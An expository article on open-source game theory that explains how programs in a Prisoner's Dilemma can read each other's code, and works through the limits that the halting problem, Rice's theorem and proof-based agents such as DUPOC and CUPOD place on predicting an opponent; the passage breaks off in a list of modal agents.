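# Undecidability and computational limits on predicting an opponent's program

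## What is a game between programs, and what counts as predicting one?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that receives the other program's source code and then returns an action on the player's behalf. Game theorists and computer scientists have studied this setting since the 1980s because it lets one side's action depend on what the other side is about to do, which is impossible in an ordinary game with simultaneous moves. A program that could work out the opponent's action from the opponent's code could cooperate exactly when the opponent does.

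Two branches of theoretical computer science describe the limits on predicting an opponent's program. Computability theory studies which questions programs can answer at all, and it shows that no program can answer certain questions about other programs. Complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to answer a question, and many predictions that are possible in principle need more of these than any player has. Most of the literature develops both limits using a single example, the Prisoner's Dilemma.

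### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D), at the same time and without a binding agreement. In each cell below, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives a version from computing. Two programmers each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. Both gain if both open their space, but each gains most if only the other does.

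Defecting scores one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does: 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a defector. Two players who each consider only their own payoff therefore both defect and get 0 each, when they could have got 2 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing their own choice alone. The dilemma comes from the order of the four payoffs, so their exact values matter little here. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses 3, 2, 1 and 0, and *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (Nakayama, 2000) uses 4, 3, 1 and 0.

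### Programs as moves

Now suppose the players submit programs, and let p(q) be the action that program p returns when given the text of program q. If Row submits p and Column submits q, Row's action is p(q), Column's action is q(p), and the table gives the payoffs. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs (p, q) such that no other program would earn Row more against q, and no other program would earn Column more against p. Tennenholtz notes that this is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which the moves are programs.

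The simplest programs ignore their input:

```
CooperateBot(opponent):
    return C

DefectBot(opponent):
    return D
```

Two DefectBots are in program equilibrium, since nothing earns more than 0 against an opponent that always defects. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, prove the general version: if a pair of definite actions is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the pair of programs that always play those actions is a program equilibrium. Readable code takes none of these old equilibria away. It does add new ones, and the shortest route to one is a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself:

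```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if opponent == my_source:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

If both players submit this text, each program finds a match and returns C, and each player gets 2. If Row switches to any other program, the texts differ, so Column's program defects and Row gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. Both are worse than 2, and by symmetry Column can't gain by switching either. The pair is therefore an equilibrium, and it yields mutual cooperation in a game played once.

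The exact-copy program is older than the term "program equilibrium". Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), who named it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, report that Preston McAfee described it in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988. According to Nakayama, Howard's paper, *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives the program twice, once in English and once in a programming language. Tennenholtz introduced the equilibrium concept and its name in 2004, though van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further. Many recent authors call the field open-source game theory, a label from *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* by Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), who have in mind institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws. Work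 on such games was almost entirely theoretical until language models learned to program. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write the competing programs and rewrite them after reading the opponent's previous code.

Tennenholtz also showed that text comparison can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Both players can submit the same text, which plays an agreed action, possibly a random one, if the opponent's text matches and punishes the opponent if it does not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the harshest punishment is defection, which holds the other player to at most 0. So if a pair of actions, random or not, gives each player an expected payoff of at least 0, some program equilibrium produces those payoffs. The payoffs can be unequal. For example, if Row always cooperates and Column cooperates half the time, Row expects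 0.5 and Column expects 2.5, and neither gains by submitting a different text.

Critch points out that adding one comment to one copy of CliqueBot makes the two copies defect against each other, even though comments don't affect how a program runs. Two players who write the same idea in Python and in C++ also defect, and get 0 each. To cooperate, players must agree beforehand on every character of their programs. Researchers want to drop this requirement, so they look for programs that respond to what an opponent does instead of how its text looks.

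The definition leaves open what happens when a program never returns an action. Tennenholtz avoids the problem by using a small language without loops, in which every program stops. Duclaux and colleagues require every admissible program to return an action against every other. Nakayama allows programs that never return an action, and accepts that some matches then have no outcome. The first two approaches keep the games well defined, but they also exclude many of the programs that would be hard to predict.

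### How a program can refer to its own code

The use of `my_source` in CliqueBot's pseudocode raises a difficulty if the game supplies only the opponent's text, because the program must then get its own text some other way. Pasting a full copy of the program into itself fails, because the resulting program is longer than the copy it contains.

Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can use its own text without receiving it as an input. It states that, for any program f with two inputs, some program with text e does on every input x exactly what f does on e and x. A programmer can therefore write f as though it will receive the final program's text as an extra input. For CliqueBot, f is the rule "return C if x equals e, otherwise return D".

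The construction is short enough to print. In the following Python program, the variable `opponent` already holds the opponent's text:

```
t = 't = %r\nme = t %% t\nprint("C" if opponent == me else "D")'
me = t % t
print("C" if opponent == me else "D")
```

The first line stores a template of the whole program, with a gap at `%r`. The second line fills that gap with a quoted copy of the template and stores the result, the exact text of all three lines, as `me`. The third line compares `me` with the opponent's source. Programmers call this trick quining. It works for any program, so pseudocode can use `my_source`, or a program's own name, without circularity.

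### Questions that a program can settle

An *algorithm* is a finite list of instructions so exact that following them takes no judgement. Long division is an example. A *Turing machine* is Alan Turing's idealised computer, with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes one symbol at a time. For example, a machine that moves along a row of n strokes and adds one more at the end computes n + 1. Logicians have proposed several other definitions of computation, and Nakayama notes that all of them turned out to be equivalent to Turing's. Theorems about Turing machines therefore hold for programs in any ordinary programming language, given unlimited memory.

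A program *halts* on an input if it eventually stops. A loop that counts down from 10 to 0 halts, and a loop that counts up from 1 until it reaches 0 does not.

A yes-or-no question is *decidable* if some program answers it correctly on every input, always halting. Whether a number is prime is decidable, and so is whether two texts are identical. A question is *semi-decidable* if some program confirms every true "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". Whether a given program halts on a given input is semi-decidable: run the program, and report "yes" once it stops. (No program decides this question, a fact known as the halting problem.)

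"Decidable" and "semi-decidable" describe questions with infinitely many instances. For one particular pair of programs, "does q cooperate with p?" has a fixed answer, and a program that only prints that answer gets it right. Prediction becomes difficult when a single method has to handle every opponent that a player might submit. This general question is at least semi-decidable, since one can run q on the text of p and wait for q to output C (cooperate).

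Nakayama gives a second way to describe semi-decidable questions. A question is semi-decidable exactly when it has the form "Is there a number y that passes this check?", where the check itself is decidable. A program can try y = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and stop if it finds one that passes. If y has an upper bound, the question becomes decidable, because there are only finitely many candidates. For programs that look for proofs, this means that "Does this statement have a proof?" is semi-decidable, while "Does it have a proof of at most a thousand symbols?" is decidable.

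A program that cooperates selectively needs a test that reads the opponent's text and passes or fails it. The test is *sound* if it passes only opponents that cooperate, and *complete* if it passes every opponent that does. CliqueBot's comparison is sound, because a true copy of CliqueBot cooperates with it, but it is not complete, because it fails CooperateBot, which would also have cooperated. A test that passes every opponent is complete but not sound, because it also passes DefectBot. A program that cooperates only when the opponent passes a sound test never gets −1, a property that Barasz and colleagues call being unexploitable, whereas a program with an incomplete test misses some chances for mutual cooperation. No test that always halts is both sound and complete against every possible program.

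### Comparing, running, proving

We say that p predicts q if, before returning its own action, p works out q(p), the action that q will return on reading p. The literature describes three main ways to do this.

Comparing texts is prediction only in a weak sense. CliqueBot's copy will cooperate with it because the designer ensured this in advance, but CliqueBot establishes nothing about any other text. A designer can list more texts to accept, though Barasz and colleagues object that the reasoning still happens outside the program. Nakayama's version recognises a whole family of "kin" programs, provided that a program can decide which programs belong to the family.

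A program p can also run its opponent q on the text of p and observe the output. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such programs simulation-based, and value them because they treat two opponents that act alike the same way, even if their code differs. This solves CliqueBot's problem with the stray comment. But if q works the same way, p runs q, which runs p, and so on forever unless something stops the recursion.

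The third method is to prove a statement about the opponent. A formal proof system consists of axioms and rules of inference in a precise language. A proof is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so it can be checked mechanically. The usual choice of system is Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, or some extension of it. A number can encode a program's text, so "q returns C on reading p" becomes a statement of arithmetic that the system may be able to prove. Duclaux and colleagues treat running and proving as closely related, because a finished run is a proof of what the program does. But a proof can also be much shorter than the run. If q counts to a trillion and then returns C whatever it has read, running it takes a trillion steps, while a proof only has to show that the loop ends and that q then returns C.

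Proof-based programs need a limit, or a search for a proof that does not exist would never stop. This limit, the proof budget k, is the maximum length, in symbols, of the proofs that a program will search through. Critch counts symbols rather than lines because even a three-line proof could have a first line too long to fit on all the computers on Earth. Critch and colleagues use a simple search that goes through all texts of up to k characters in alphabetical order and checks whether each is a valid proof of the statement in question.

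```
proof_search(k, statement):
    for each text of at most k symbols:
        if the text is a valid proof of the statement:
            return True
    return False
```

On top of this search they build two programs. The first is DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation":

```
DUPOC(k)(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent(DUPOC(k)) == C"):
        return C
    else:
        return D
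```

The second is CUPOD(k), for "cooperate unless proof of defection":

```
CUPOD(k)(opponent):
    if proof_search(k, "opponent(CUPOD(k)) == D"):
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Each program mentions itself in the statement it tries to prove, which the recursion theorem allows. Each always halts, even against an opponent that runs forever, because it searches only the finitely many texts of at most k symbols. Critch and colleagues assume that the proof system proves only true statements. On that assumption, DUPOC(k) cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with it, and CUPOD(k) defects only against opponents that defect against it.

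When the search fails, each program takes its default action. The failure means only that no proof of at most k symbols exists, and is not evidence that the statement is false. For example, if the shortest proof that an opponent cooperates with DUPOC(k) has k + 1 symbols, DUPOC(k) will defect even though the opponent cooperates.

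## Why can no program predict every other program?

A player that predicts its opponent by running the opponent's program gets an answer only if that program stops. The player cannot always determine in advance whether it will, because the halting problem is undecidable: no program can determine, for every program p and input x, whether p eventually stops on x.

### The halting problem

The usual proof supposes that a solution exists and then builds a program that the solution gets wrong. Let `halts(p, x)` be a program that always stops, returning True if p halts on x and False if it doesn't. Anyone who has it can write this:

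```
Spoiler(p):
    if halts(p, p):
        loop forever
    else:
        return
```

Spoiler reads a program's text p, uses `halts` to find out whether p would stop on reading its own text, and then does the opposite of what `halts` predicts. When Spoiler is given its own text, it calls `halts(Spoiler, Spoiler)`. If the call returns True, Spoiler enters the loop and never stops, so True was wrong. If it returns False, Spoiler stops at once, so False was wrong. `halts` must return one or the other, so it is wrong about Spoiler, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right. The argument doesn't depend on how `halts` works, so it applies to any program proposed for the job.

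Whether a given program stops has a definite answer, even though no program can find that answer in every case. E. G. Daylight, who writes on the history of computing, recounts a dispute over this point that ran in *The Computer Journal* in 1965. Christopher Strachey had published a very short version of the proof and concluded that the function `halts` could not exist. H. G. ApSimon replied that it exists by definition, since every program either stops or doesn't. Daylight agrees with ApSimon that the function exists, although no program computes it.

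Alan Turing proved a slightly different version of this theorem in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). His machines were supposed to print digits forever, and he proved that no machine can tell, for every machine, whether it will keep printing them. The version about stopping seems to come from Martin Davis in the 1950s, as Lucas (2021) explains in *The origins of the halting problem*. Textbooks usually credit that version to Turing too, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) quotes several that do.

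Turing's proof that no program can test whether any given machine will print digits forever relies on a machine that gets stuck simulating itself. Suppose such a tester exists. Turing uses it to build a machine H that goes through all machine descriptions in order and keeps those that pass the test. When H finds the nth such machine, it computes the first n digits of that machine's output and prints the nth. Each of these steps ends, so H prints digits forever, and its own description must pass the test. But when H reaches its own description, it has to compute the very digit it is about to print, which means starting the same calculation again, without end. Two programs that each run the other get stuck in the same way. Turing considered the shorter proof by reversal sound, but he thought it might leave readers feeling that "there must be something wrong".

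He then showed that no machine can determine whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a 0. A player trying to predict whether its opponent will print C faces a similar problem.

### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result from halting to everything else that a program might do. Two programs behave alike if, on every input, they return the same thing or both run forever. Call a property of programs *behavioural* if programs that behave alike either all have it or all lack it, and *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. Rice's theorem is that no non-trivial behavioural property is decidable. (Rice worked with the sets of numbers that programs list, but the theorem carries over to inputs and outputs.)

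Take the property "cooperates with me", where "me" stands for one fixed program text. It is behavioural, because it depends only on what the opponent returns on reading that text. It is non-trivial, because CooperateBot has it and DefectBot lacks it. To see that it is undecidable, take any program P and any input x, and write this opponent:

```
Q(opponent):
    run P on x
    return C
```

We can write Q without knowing whether P halts, by pasting P and x into a template that runs P on x and then cooperates. If P halts on x, Q reaches its last line and cooperates with every opponent. If P runs forever, so does Q, and it never cooperates. So Q cooperates with any given opponent if and only if P halts on x.

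Suppose that a program `cooperates_with_me(q)` always stopped with the right answer. Anyone could then find out whether P halts on x by writing Q and passing its text to `cooperates_with_me`. That would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists. The proof doesn't depend on which program "me" is, so the result holds for CooperateBot as well as for DUPOC(k).

The same template proves the general theorem. If a program that never returns anything lacks a given non-trivial behavioural property, some other program A has it. Replacing the line `return C` with an instruction to behave like A produces a program that has the property if and only if P halts. If the program that never returns anything has the property, the same argument can be applied to the opposite property, since a test for one would also decide the other. The theorem therefore covers "defects against DefectBot", "halts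 against every opponent" and "behaves exactly like CliqueBot".

### Opponents that never act

When Q doesn't cooperate, it runs forever without returning an action. The proof therefore depends on opponents that never act, and a game could exclude them. If every possible opponent is guaranteed to halt on every input, a player can run q on its own text and read off the action. The run may take a long time, but it always ends, so "cooperates with me" becomes decidable.

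The player can't get this knowledge by testing opponents, because "halts on every input" is a non-trivial behavioural property. No program can list all the computable functions that are defined on every input either, as Avigad (2005) notes in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*. Suppose a program could list every always-halting program that returns C or D, as t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on. A new program could then take input n, run tₙ on n and return the other action. It would always halt, but it would differ from each tₙ on input n, so the list would be incomplete. Any mechanical rule that admits only halting programs, such as Tennenholtz's ban on loops, therefore excludes some programs that do halt.

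Such a rule must also exclude a predictor that runs whatever opponent it receives, because it would run copies of itself forever if it received its own code. Unless something stops the recursion, a player can rely on running its opponents only if they can't run it.

### The contrarian program

A predictor that always stops, by whatever method, avoids this regress. It can still fail, even when every program involved halts. Let `predict(q, m)` be a program that always stops and returns C or D as its forecast of what q will return on reading the text m. Build a contrarian from it:

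```
Contrarian(opponent):
    if predict(my_source, opponent) == C:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Contrarian always halts, because `predict` does. It returns D if the forecast is C, and C if the forecast is D, so `predict` is wrong about Contrarian's move against every opponent.

Suppose that `predict` runs q on m for 1,000 steps, reports q's action if q has returned one by then, and otherwise guesses D. Contrarian starts by calling `predict` on itself. `predict` starts running a copy of Contrarian, which calls `predict`, which starts running another copy. Each copy needs more than 1,000 steps to finish, so the outermost `predict` reaches its limit before its copy returns. It guesses D, and Contrarian returns C.

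This happens whatever Contrarian reads, so this contrarian behaves exactly like CooperateBot. A predictor with a large enough step limit would predict it correctly, but would be wrong about the contrarian built from that predictor. Every predictor that always halts is therefore wrong about some program, though no single program defeats every predictor.

In a program game, the contrarian receives its opponent's text, so it doesn't need a built-in copy of the predictor. Let p be a player that always halts and cooperates exactly when it forecasts that its opponent will cooperate. The contrarian can run p on the contrarian's own text, see what p does, and do the opposite, which makes p's forecast wrong. This refutes the claim that p predicts every opponent, provided that the contrarian has time to run p to the end and that neither program randomises. It is a poor way to play the Prisoner's Dilemma,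 however, because the contrarian cooperates whenever p defects and then gets −1.

Aaronson (2011), in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, isolates this obstacle in what he calls the Consistent Guessing Problem. A solution would be a program that always halts and, given any program, reports that program's yes-or-no answer if it gives one. If the given program runs forever, the solution may report either answer. No solution exists, because the contrarian built from any supposed solution halts with an answer different from the one the solution reports.

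Consistent guessing is easier than solving the halting problem. An *oracle* is a hypothetical device that correctly answers every question of one kind. With an oracle for halting, a program could guess consistently by running p and reporting the result if the oracle answers that p halts, and reporting anything otherwise. But Taylor (2024), in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*, proves that no program can solve the halting problem using a consistent-guessing oracle if it has to work with every such oracle, whatever the oracle answers about programs that run forever. The contrarian argument therefore rules out a weaker kind of predictor than the halting problem does.

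A predictor that searches for proofs also fails against the contrarian. Suppose it goes through all proofs until it finds one showing that q returns C on m or one showing that q does not. If the proof system settled every statement of this kind, the search would always end. If the system were also consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, the predictor would be right about every q that halts. The contrarian rules out such a predictor. Aaronson shows that, as a result, any consistent system able to reason about programs leaves some statements about them neither proved nor refuted, provided that a program can check its proofs. This is the stronger version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that J. Barkley Rosser proved in 1936.

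### What Rice's theorem leaves alone

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text. A player can always find out whether its opponent's text is identical to its own, has fewer than a thousand characters, or contains a loop. "Does q cooperate with me within 1,000 steps?" is also decidable, since the player can run q for 1,000 steps. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this question either, because the answer can differ between two programs that return the same actions at different speeds.

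Restricting the class of programs can also make a question decidable. Some programming languages, such as Coq, accept a program only if an automatic check of its structure guarantees that it will halt. A program can decide whether an opponent written in such a language cooperates with it by running the opponent. This works only for questions about finitely many inputs. Rice showed that, when every program halts on every input, his theorem still holds for questions about the set of all values a program returns. It holds even for "primitive recursive" functions, which programs can compute using only loops that each have a number of rounds fixed before the loop starts. "Does q cooperate with anyone?" is a question about that set, so it stays undecidable.

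People can also prove things about particular programs, such as that CooperateBot cooperates, without a general method. Rice added that there would of course be "special methods for particular functions".

The theorem rules out an algorithm that works for all programs, but it doesn't stop anyone from proving things about specific ones. *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, takes the theorem to mean much more. It argues that an agent can't reliably learn from another agent's source code how the other makes decisions, or even learn this about itself from its own code. One reply points out that the theorem allows proofs about specific programs, and another objects that the question's argument would also mean nobody could ever establish any property of any program.

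The theorem guarantees that every method fails to predict some program, but it doesn't rule out that each program can be predicted by some method. A method can also fail by answering "don't know" and still be right whenever it makes a prediction, and its designer can keep extending it to cover more programs. Some programs will always be left over, but the theorem doesn't establish how common they are among the programs that players submit. Players choose what to submit, and one who wants cooperation from a program that reads code has good reason to write a program whose own cooperation is easy to prove.

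### From one opponent to all of them

Undecidable questions differ in difficulty. "Does q cooperate with me?" is at least semi-decidable, but "Does q cooperate with everyone?" is harder, because a tester can observe q with only finitely many opponents in any finite time, and q might not cooperate with the next one.

That alone doesn't exclude some cleverer way of confirming universal cooperation. The following program does. Take any P and x again:

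```
Patient(opponent):
    run P on x for as many steps as opponent has characters
    if P has halted:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

Patient always halts. If P never halts on x, Patient cooperates with everyone. If P halts after t steps, Patient defects against every opponent whose text has at least t characters. Confirming that Patient cooperates with everyone would therefore confirm that P never halts. A procedure that could do this in every true case would solve the halting problem, because we could run P alongside it to catch the cases where P halts. So "cooperates with everyone" is not even semi-decidable, whether or not all opponents halt. Rice proved a general result of this kind, that a property is not semi-decidable if it belongs only to programs that list infinitely many numbers.

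If programs always halt, a tester can at least confirm that a program q does not cooperate with everyone, by trying one opponent after another until q defects. Without that guarantee, a tester cannot always confirm even this. The earlier program Q cooperates with everyone if and only if P halts, so confirming that Q does not cooperate with everyone would again confirm that P never halts.

| Question about q | If q may run forever | If q always halts |
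|---|---|---|
| Is q's text identical to mine? | Decidable | Decidable |
| Does q cooperate with me within 1,000 steps? | Decidable | Decidable |
| Does q cooperate with me? | Only "yes" can be confirmed | Decidable |
| Does q cooperate with at least one opponent? | Only "yes" can be confirmed | Only "yes" can be confirmed |
| Does q cooperate with everyone? | Neither answer can be confirmed | Only "no" can be confirmed |

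Rice also proved that no program can confirm, in every true case, that another program lists exactly a given set of numbers. The same limit applies to confirming that two programs behave the same way. A version of CliqueBot that ignored stray comments and recognised its copies by their behaviour therefore couldn't confirm every true match.

Writing the questions out in full shows how they differ in difficulty. The program q cooperates with me if *there is* a number of steps after which it returns C on my text, and it cooperates with everyone if *for every* opponent *there is* such a number. Logicians rank questions by how many times "there is" and "for every" alternate, and call this ranking the arithmetical hierarchy. An oracle for halting would settle "cooperates with me" for every ordinary program, but not "cooperates with everyone". A program could still use the oracle to confirm a "no"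 to the second question, by checking opponents one at a time until it reached one with which q doesn't cooperate. The oracle wouldn't get rid of contrarians either. Taylor shows that a program with access to a halting oracle can't decide halting for all programs with the same access, because one of them can look up the prediction about itself and do the opposite.

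## What must a test for cooperation give up?

No test for cooperation that always halts is both sound and complete. Let p be a player that cooperates if its opponent passes the test and defects otherwise, and let it play the contrarian program, which does the opposite of whatever its opponent does. If the contrarian passes, p cooperates and the contrarian defects, so the test has passed a defector and is not sound. If the contrarian fails, p defects and the contrarian cooperates, so the test has failed a cooperator and is not complete.

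The designer of p can choose which of these errors to risk. If p wrongly passes a defector, p gets −1 and the defector gets 3. If p wrongly fails a cooperator, p gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. A sound test makes only the second error, which hurts only the cooperator, while a complete test makes only the first, which hurts only p.

### What each method gets wrong

A player can run its opponent for up to N steps instead of comparing texts as CliqueBot does. If the opponent returns an action in that time, the run shows what it will do. Otherwise the test is inconclusive and the player needs a default action. Defecting by default wrongly fails cooperators that take more than N steps, while cooperating by default wrongly passes defectors that take that long. Anyone can write such a defector by making a program count to N before it returns D.

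DUPOC and CUPOD differ in the same way. DUPOC already defects when it finds no proof of cooperation, so having it also search for proofs of defection would not change its behavior. CUPOD cooperates when it finds no proof of defection, so the opponents it misclassifies are defectors.

| Test | Whom it wrongly passes | Whom it wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|
| Compare texts | Nobody | Cooperators with any other text |
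| Run for N steps, default D | Nobody | Cooperators that take longer |
| Run for N steps, default C | Defectors that take longer | Nobody |
| DUPOC(k) | Nobody | Cooperators whose cooperation has no proof within k symbols |
| CUPOD(k) | Defectors whose defection has no proof within k symbols | Nobody |

Allowing longer proofs reduces the errors. In an example from Critch and colleagues, CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot and gets −1, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters. With a limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

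### Why DUPOC is never exploited

Critch and colleagues derive the guarantees for DUPOC and CUPOD by assuming that the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements.

DUPOC(k) cooperates with an opponent q only after its search finds a proof of "q(DUPOC(k)) == C". Because the proof system is sound, q does cooperate whenever such a proof exists. DUPOC(k) therefore never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, so it never gets −1.

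CUPOD(k) defects against q only after its search has found a proof of "q(CUPOD(k)) == D". The proven statement is also true, so q defects too. CUPOD(k) therefore never exploits a cooperator, so it never gets 3.

Both guarantees hold at every budget and against every opponent, because the proofs don't depend on how long a search takes. But whether a search succeeds does depend on the budget. DUPOC(k) cooperates with CooperateBot only if k is large enough for a proof to fit. Duclaux and colleagues prove that some budget is large enough, but they don't compute it.

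The guarantees also determine what happens against the contrarian. DUPOC(k) can't cooperate with a defector, so it defects and the contrarian cooperates. CUPOD(k) can't defect against a cooperator, so it cooperates and the contrarian defects. Both errors occur for every k, so increasing the budget can't remove them.

These results all depend on the proof system being sound. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so with a large enough budget, DUPOC would cooperate with everyone, CUPOD would defect against everyone, and neither program's guarantee would hold.

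### Cooperation that is easy to verify

To get 2 from DUPOC, an opponent must cooperate in a way that DUPOC can verify within its budget. Critch and colleagues point out that DUPOC therefore doesn't reward cooperators made of "spaghetti code".

A program can be hard to verify even if nobody meant it to be. For example, a program might check every even number from 4 to a trillion and return C if each is the sum of two primes, and D otherwise. Mathematicians have checked these numbers, so we know that the program cooperates. But nobody knows a proof that avoids checking them all, so DUPOC with a budget of a billion symbols would probably defect. The programmer can fix this by deleting the check and returning C directly.

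DUPOC thus gives programmers a reason to simplify cooperative code. CUPOD gives them a reason to complicate code that defects, since CUPOD defects only if it can prove that its opponent defects. Deliberately making code unreadable hurts programmers against DUPOC and can help them against CUPOD.

With large budgets, two copies of DUPOC cooperate with each other and two copies of CUPOD defect, although Critch and colleagues report that many readers expect CUPOD to achieve mutual cooperation more easily because it seems nicer. They also ask whether a population containing DUPOC would evolve to reward verifiable cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues provide some evidence from a simulation of eight programs, in which those that scored above average became more common. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full mutual cooperation, with DUPOC surviving in every one and CUPOD in none. Two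 of the match-ups depend on an unsolved question about proof lengths, and with the opposite answer, 959 of the 1,000 populations reached full cooperation. The eight programs were hand-picked and are a small sample of what players could submit.

### When DUPOC meets CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC(k) defects and CUPOD(k) cooperates when they play each other at large budgets, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they must take opposite actions. DUPOC can't cooperate with a defector, so only the conjectured outcome would remain. But the proof system might not treat C and D alike. If it represents C by 0 and D by 1, a proof that a program returns 0 might be shorter than the corresponding proof for 1, so one program's search could succeed while the other's fails.

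Duclaux and colleagues solved the problem in 2026 by building a proof system that is symmetric between the two actions. They add two symbols to Peano Arithmetic, one for C and one for D, and an axiom that one of them equals 0 and the other equals 1, without specifying which. Swapping the two symbols throughout a proof therefore produces a proof of the swapped statement with the same length. They also name programs so that swapping the symbols in DUPOC's name gives CUPOD's.

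When the programs meet, they search for proofs of these statements:

```
DUPOC(k) searches for:   CUPOD(k)(DUPOC(k)) == C
CUPOD(k) searches for:   DUPOC(k)(CUPOD(k)) == D
```

DUPOC searches for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD searches for a proof that DUPOC defects. Swapping C and D turns each program into the other, so it also turns each of these statements into the other. Therefore either both statements have a proof within k symbols or neither does. If both did, DUPOC would cooperate and CUPOD would defect, which is impossible because DUPOC is never exploited. So both searches fail and both programs take their default action, with DUPOC defecting and getting 3 while CUPOD cooperates and gets −1.

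DUPOC wrongly rejects a cooperator, and CUPOD wrongly accepts a defector. Increasing both programs' budgets doesn't help, because the theorem holds for every k.

Duclaux and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematical proofs, so a slip in the logic is unlikely. But the theorem covers only their proof system, and only programs with equal budgets. In a system that treats C and D differently, the argument doesn't rule out that one program's search succeeds and the other's fails. If only DUPOC's search succeeds, both programs cooperate, and if only CUPOD's does, both defect.

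### How many errors cooperation can survive

A player might accept a test that makes both kinds of error if it doesn't make them too often. Suppose a test passes disguised defectors at rate a and fails cooperators at rate b. A designer facing this test can submit either a cooperator or a disguised defector.

The cooperator gets 2 if it passes and −1 if it fails. The defector gets 3 if it passes and 0 if it fails. Their expected payoffs are:

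```
cooperator:   2(1 − b) − 1·b  =  2 − 3b
defector:     3a + 0(1 − a)   =  3a
```

Suppose a test cooperates with defectors at rate a and defects against cooperators at rate b. With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, the expected payoff is 2 − 3b for submitting a cooperator and 3a for submitting a defector, so the cooperator does at least as well when a + b ≤ 2/3. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the expected payoffs are 1.1 for the cooperator and 0.6 for the defector. If both rates are 0.4, they are 0.8 and 1.2, and the test no longer encourages cooperation. Any test that ignores the opponent's program, such as a coin toss, has a + b = 1. The limit depends on the payoffs, and falls to 1/2 when they are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

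Both errors equally weaken the designer's reason to cooperate. The tester, however, loses a point by wrongly passing a defector (−1 instead of 0) and gains one by wrongly failing a cooperator (3 instead of 2). A tester maximizing only its score in the current match would therefore fail everyone. Greater accuracy benefits it only if designers respond to its test. Even then, a sound test can wrongly fail up to two thirds of cooperators before defecting becomes the better choice for designers.

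### Opponents that read the test first

The rates a and b are averages over some collection of programs, but a designer who has read the test can choose which program to submit. If a single defector passes, the designer can submit that one and get 3 every time, even if the test catches a million others. A low value of a on past opponents doesn't protect against this.

When opponents choose their programs after reading the test, a high value of b does less harm, because a designer who wants to cooperate can choose a cooperator that passes. CliqueBot rejects almost every cooperator, but anyone who knows its text can submit a copy. So it matters whether any defector passes and whether designers can find a cooperator that does.

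The definition of program equilibrium already covers opponents like this, since it requires that no other program would earn more against the one submitted. Suppose p and q cooperate with each other and each get 2. If p would cooperate with some defector, q's designer could switch to that defector and get 3. Otherwise, no switch can earn more than 2. Two programs that cooperate with each other are therefore in equilibrium exactly when neither is exploitable, which is a strong reason to prefer sound tests to complete ones.

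A test for cooperation can't be sound if it only runs the opponent's program on sample inputs. Duclaux and colleagues observe that a player who sees only how a program behaves on test inputs can't detect a change in its behaviour on any other input. A designer can submit a program that cooperates on every test input and defects in the match. Such testing works only if the program can't distinguish a test from the match.

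A sound test also doesn't protect a player from every kind of hostile opponent. Duclaux and colleagues define a "troll" program that cooperates with everyone except an exact copy of DUPOC(k). Both programs defect when they meet, so DUPOC isn't exploited, but it gets 0 where CooperateBot would get 2. Barasz and colleagues note that an opponent can punish any feature of a program's code in this way, so no program does best against every opponent.

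### Languages in which outcomes are decidable

Designers can also reduce errors by restricting what programs can do. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing opponents' code proved so fragile in a 2013 tournament of programs that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament gave programs a built-in way to run their opponents in isolation.

Barasz and colleagues restrict programs much further, to modal agents. A modal agent's rule is built only from statements about what the opponent does against the agent itself and against simpler modal agents. The rule can combine these statements using "and", "or", "not" and the symbol □, which means "Peano Arithmetic proves that", but every mention of an action must come after a □. A modal agent can therefore respond to what is provable about its opponent, but not directly to what its opponent does. This excludes the contrarian,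 whose rule is to do the opposite of whatever its opponent does.

Two modal agents serve as the main examples:

- **FairBot** cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with it. It is DUPOC without a limit on the length of proofs.
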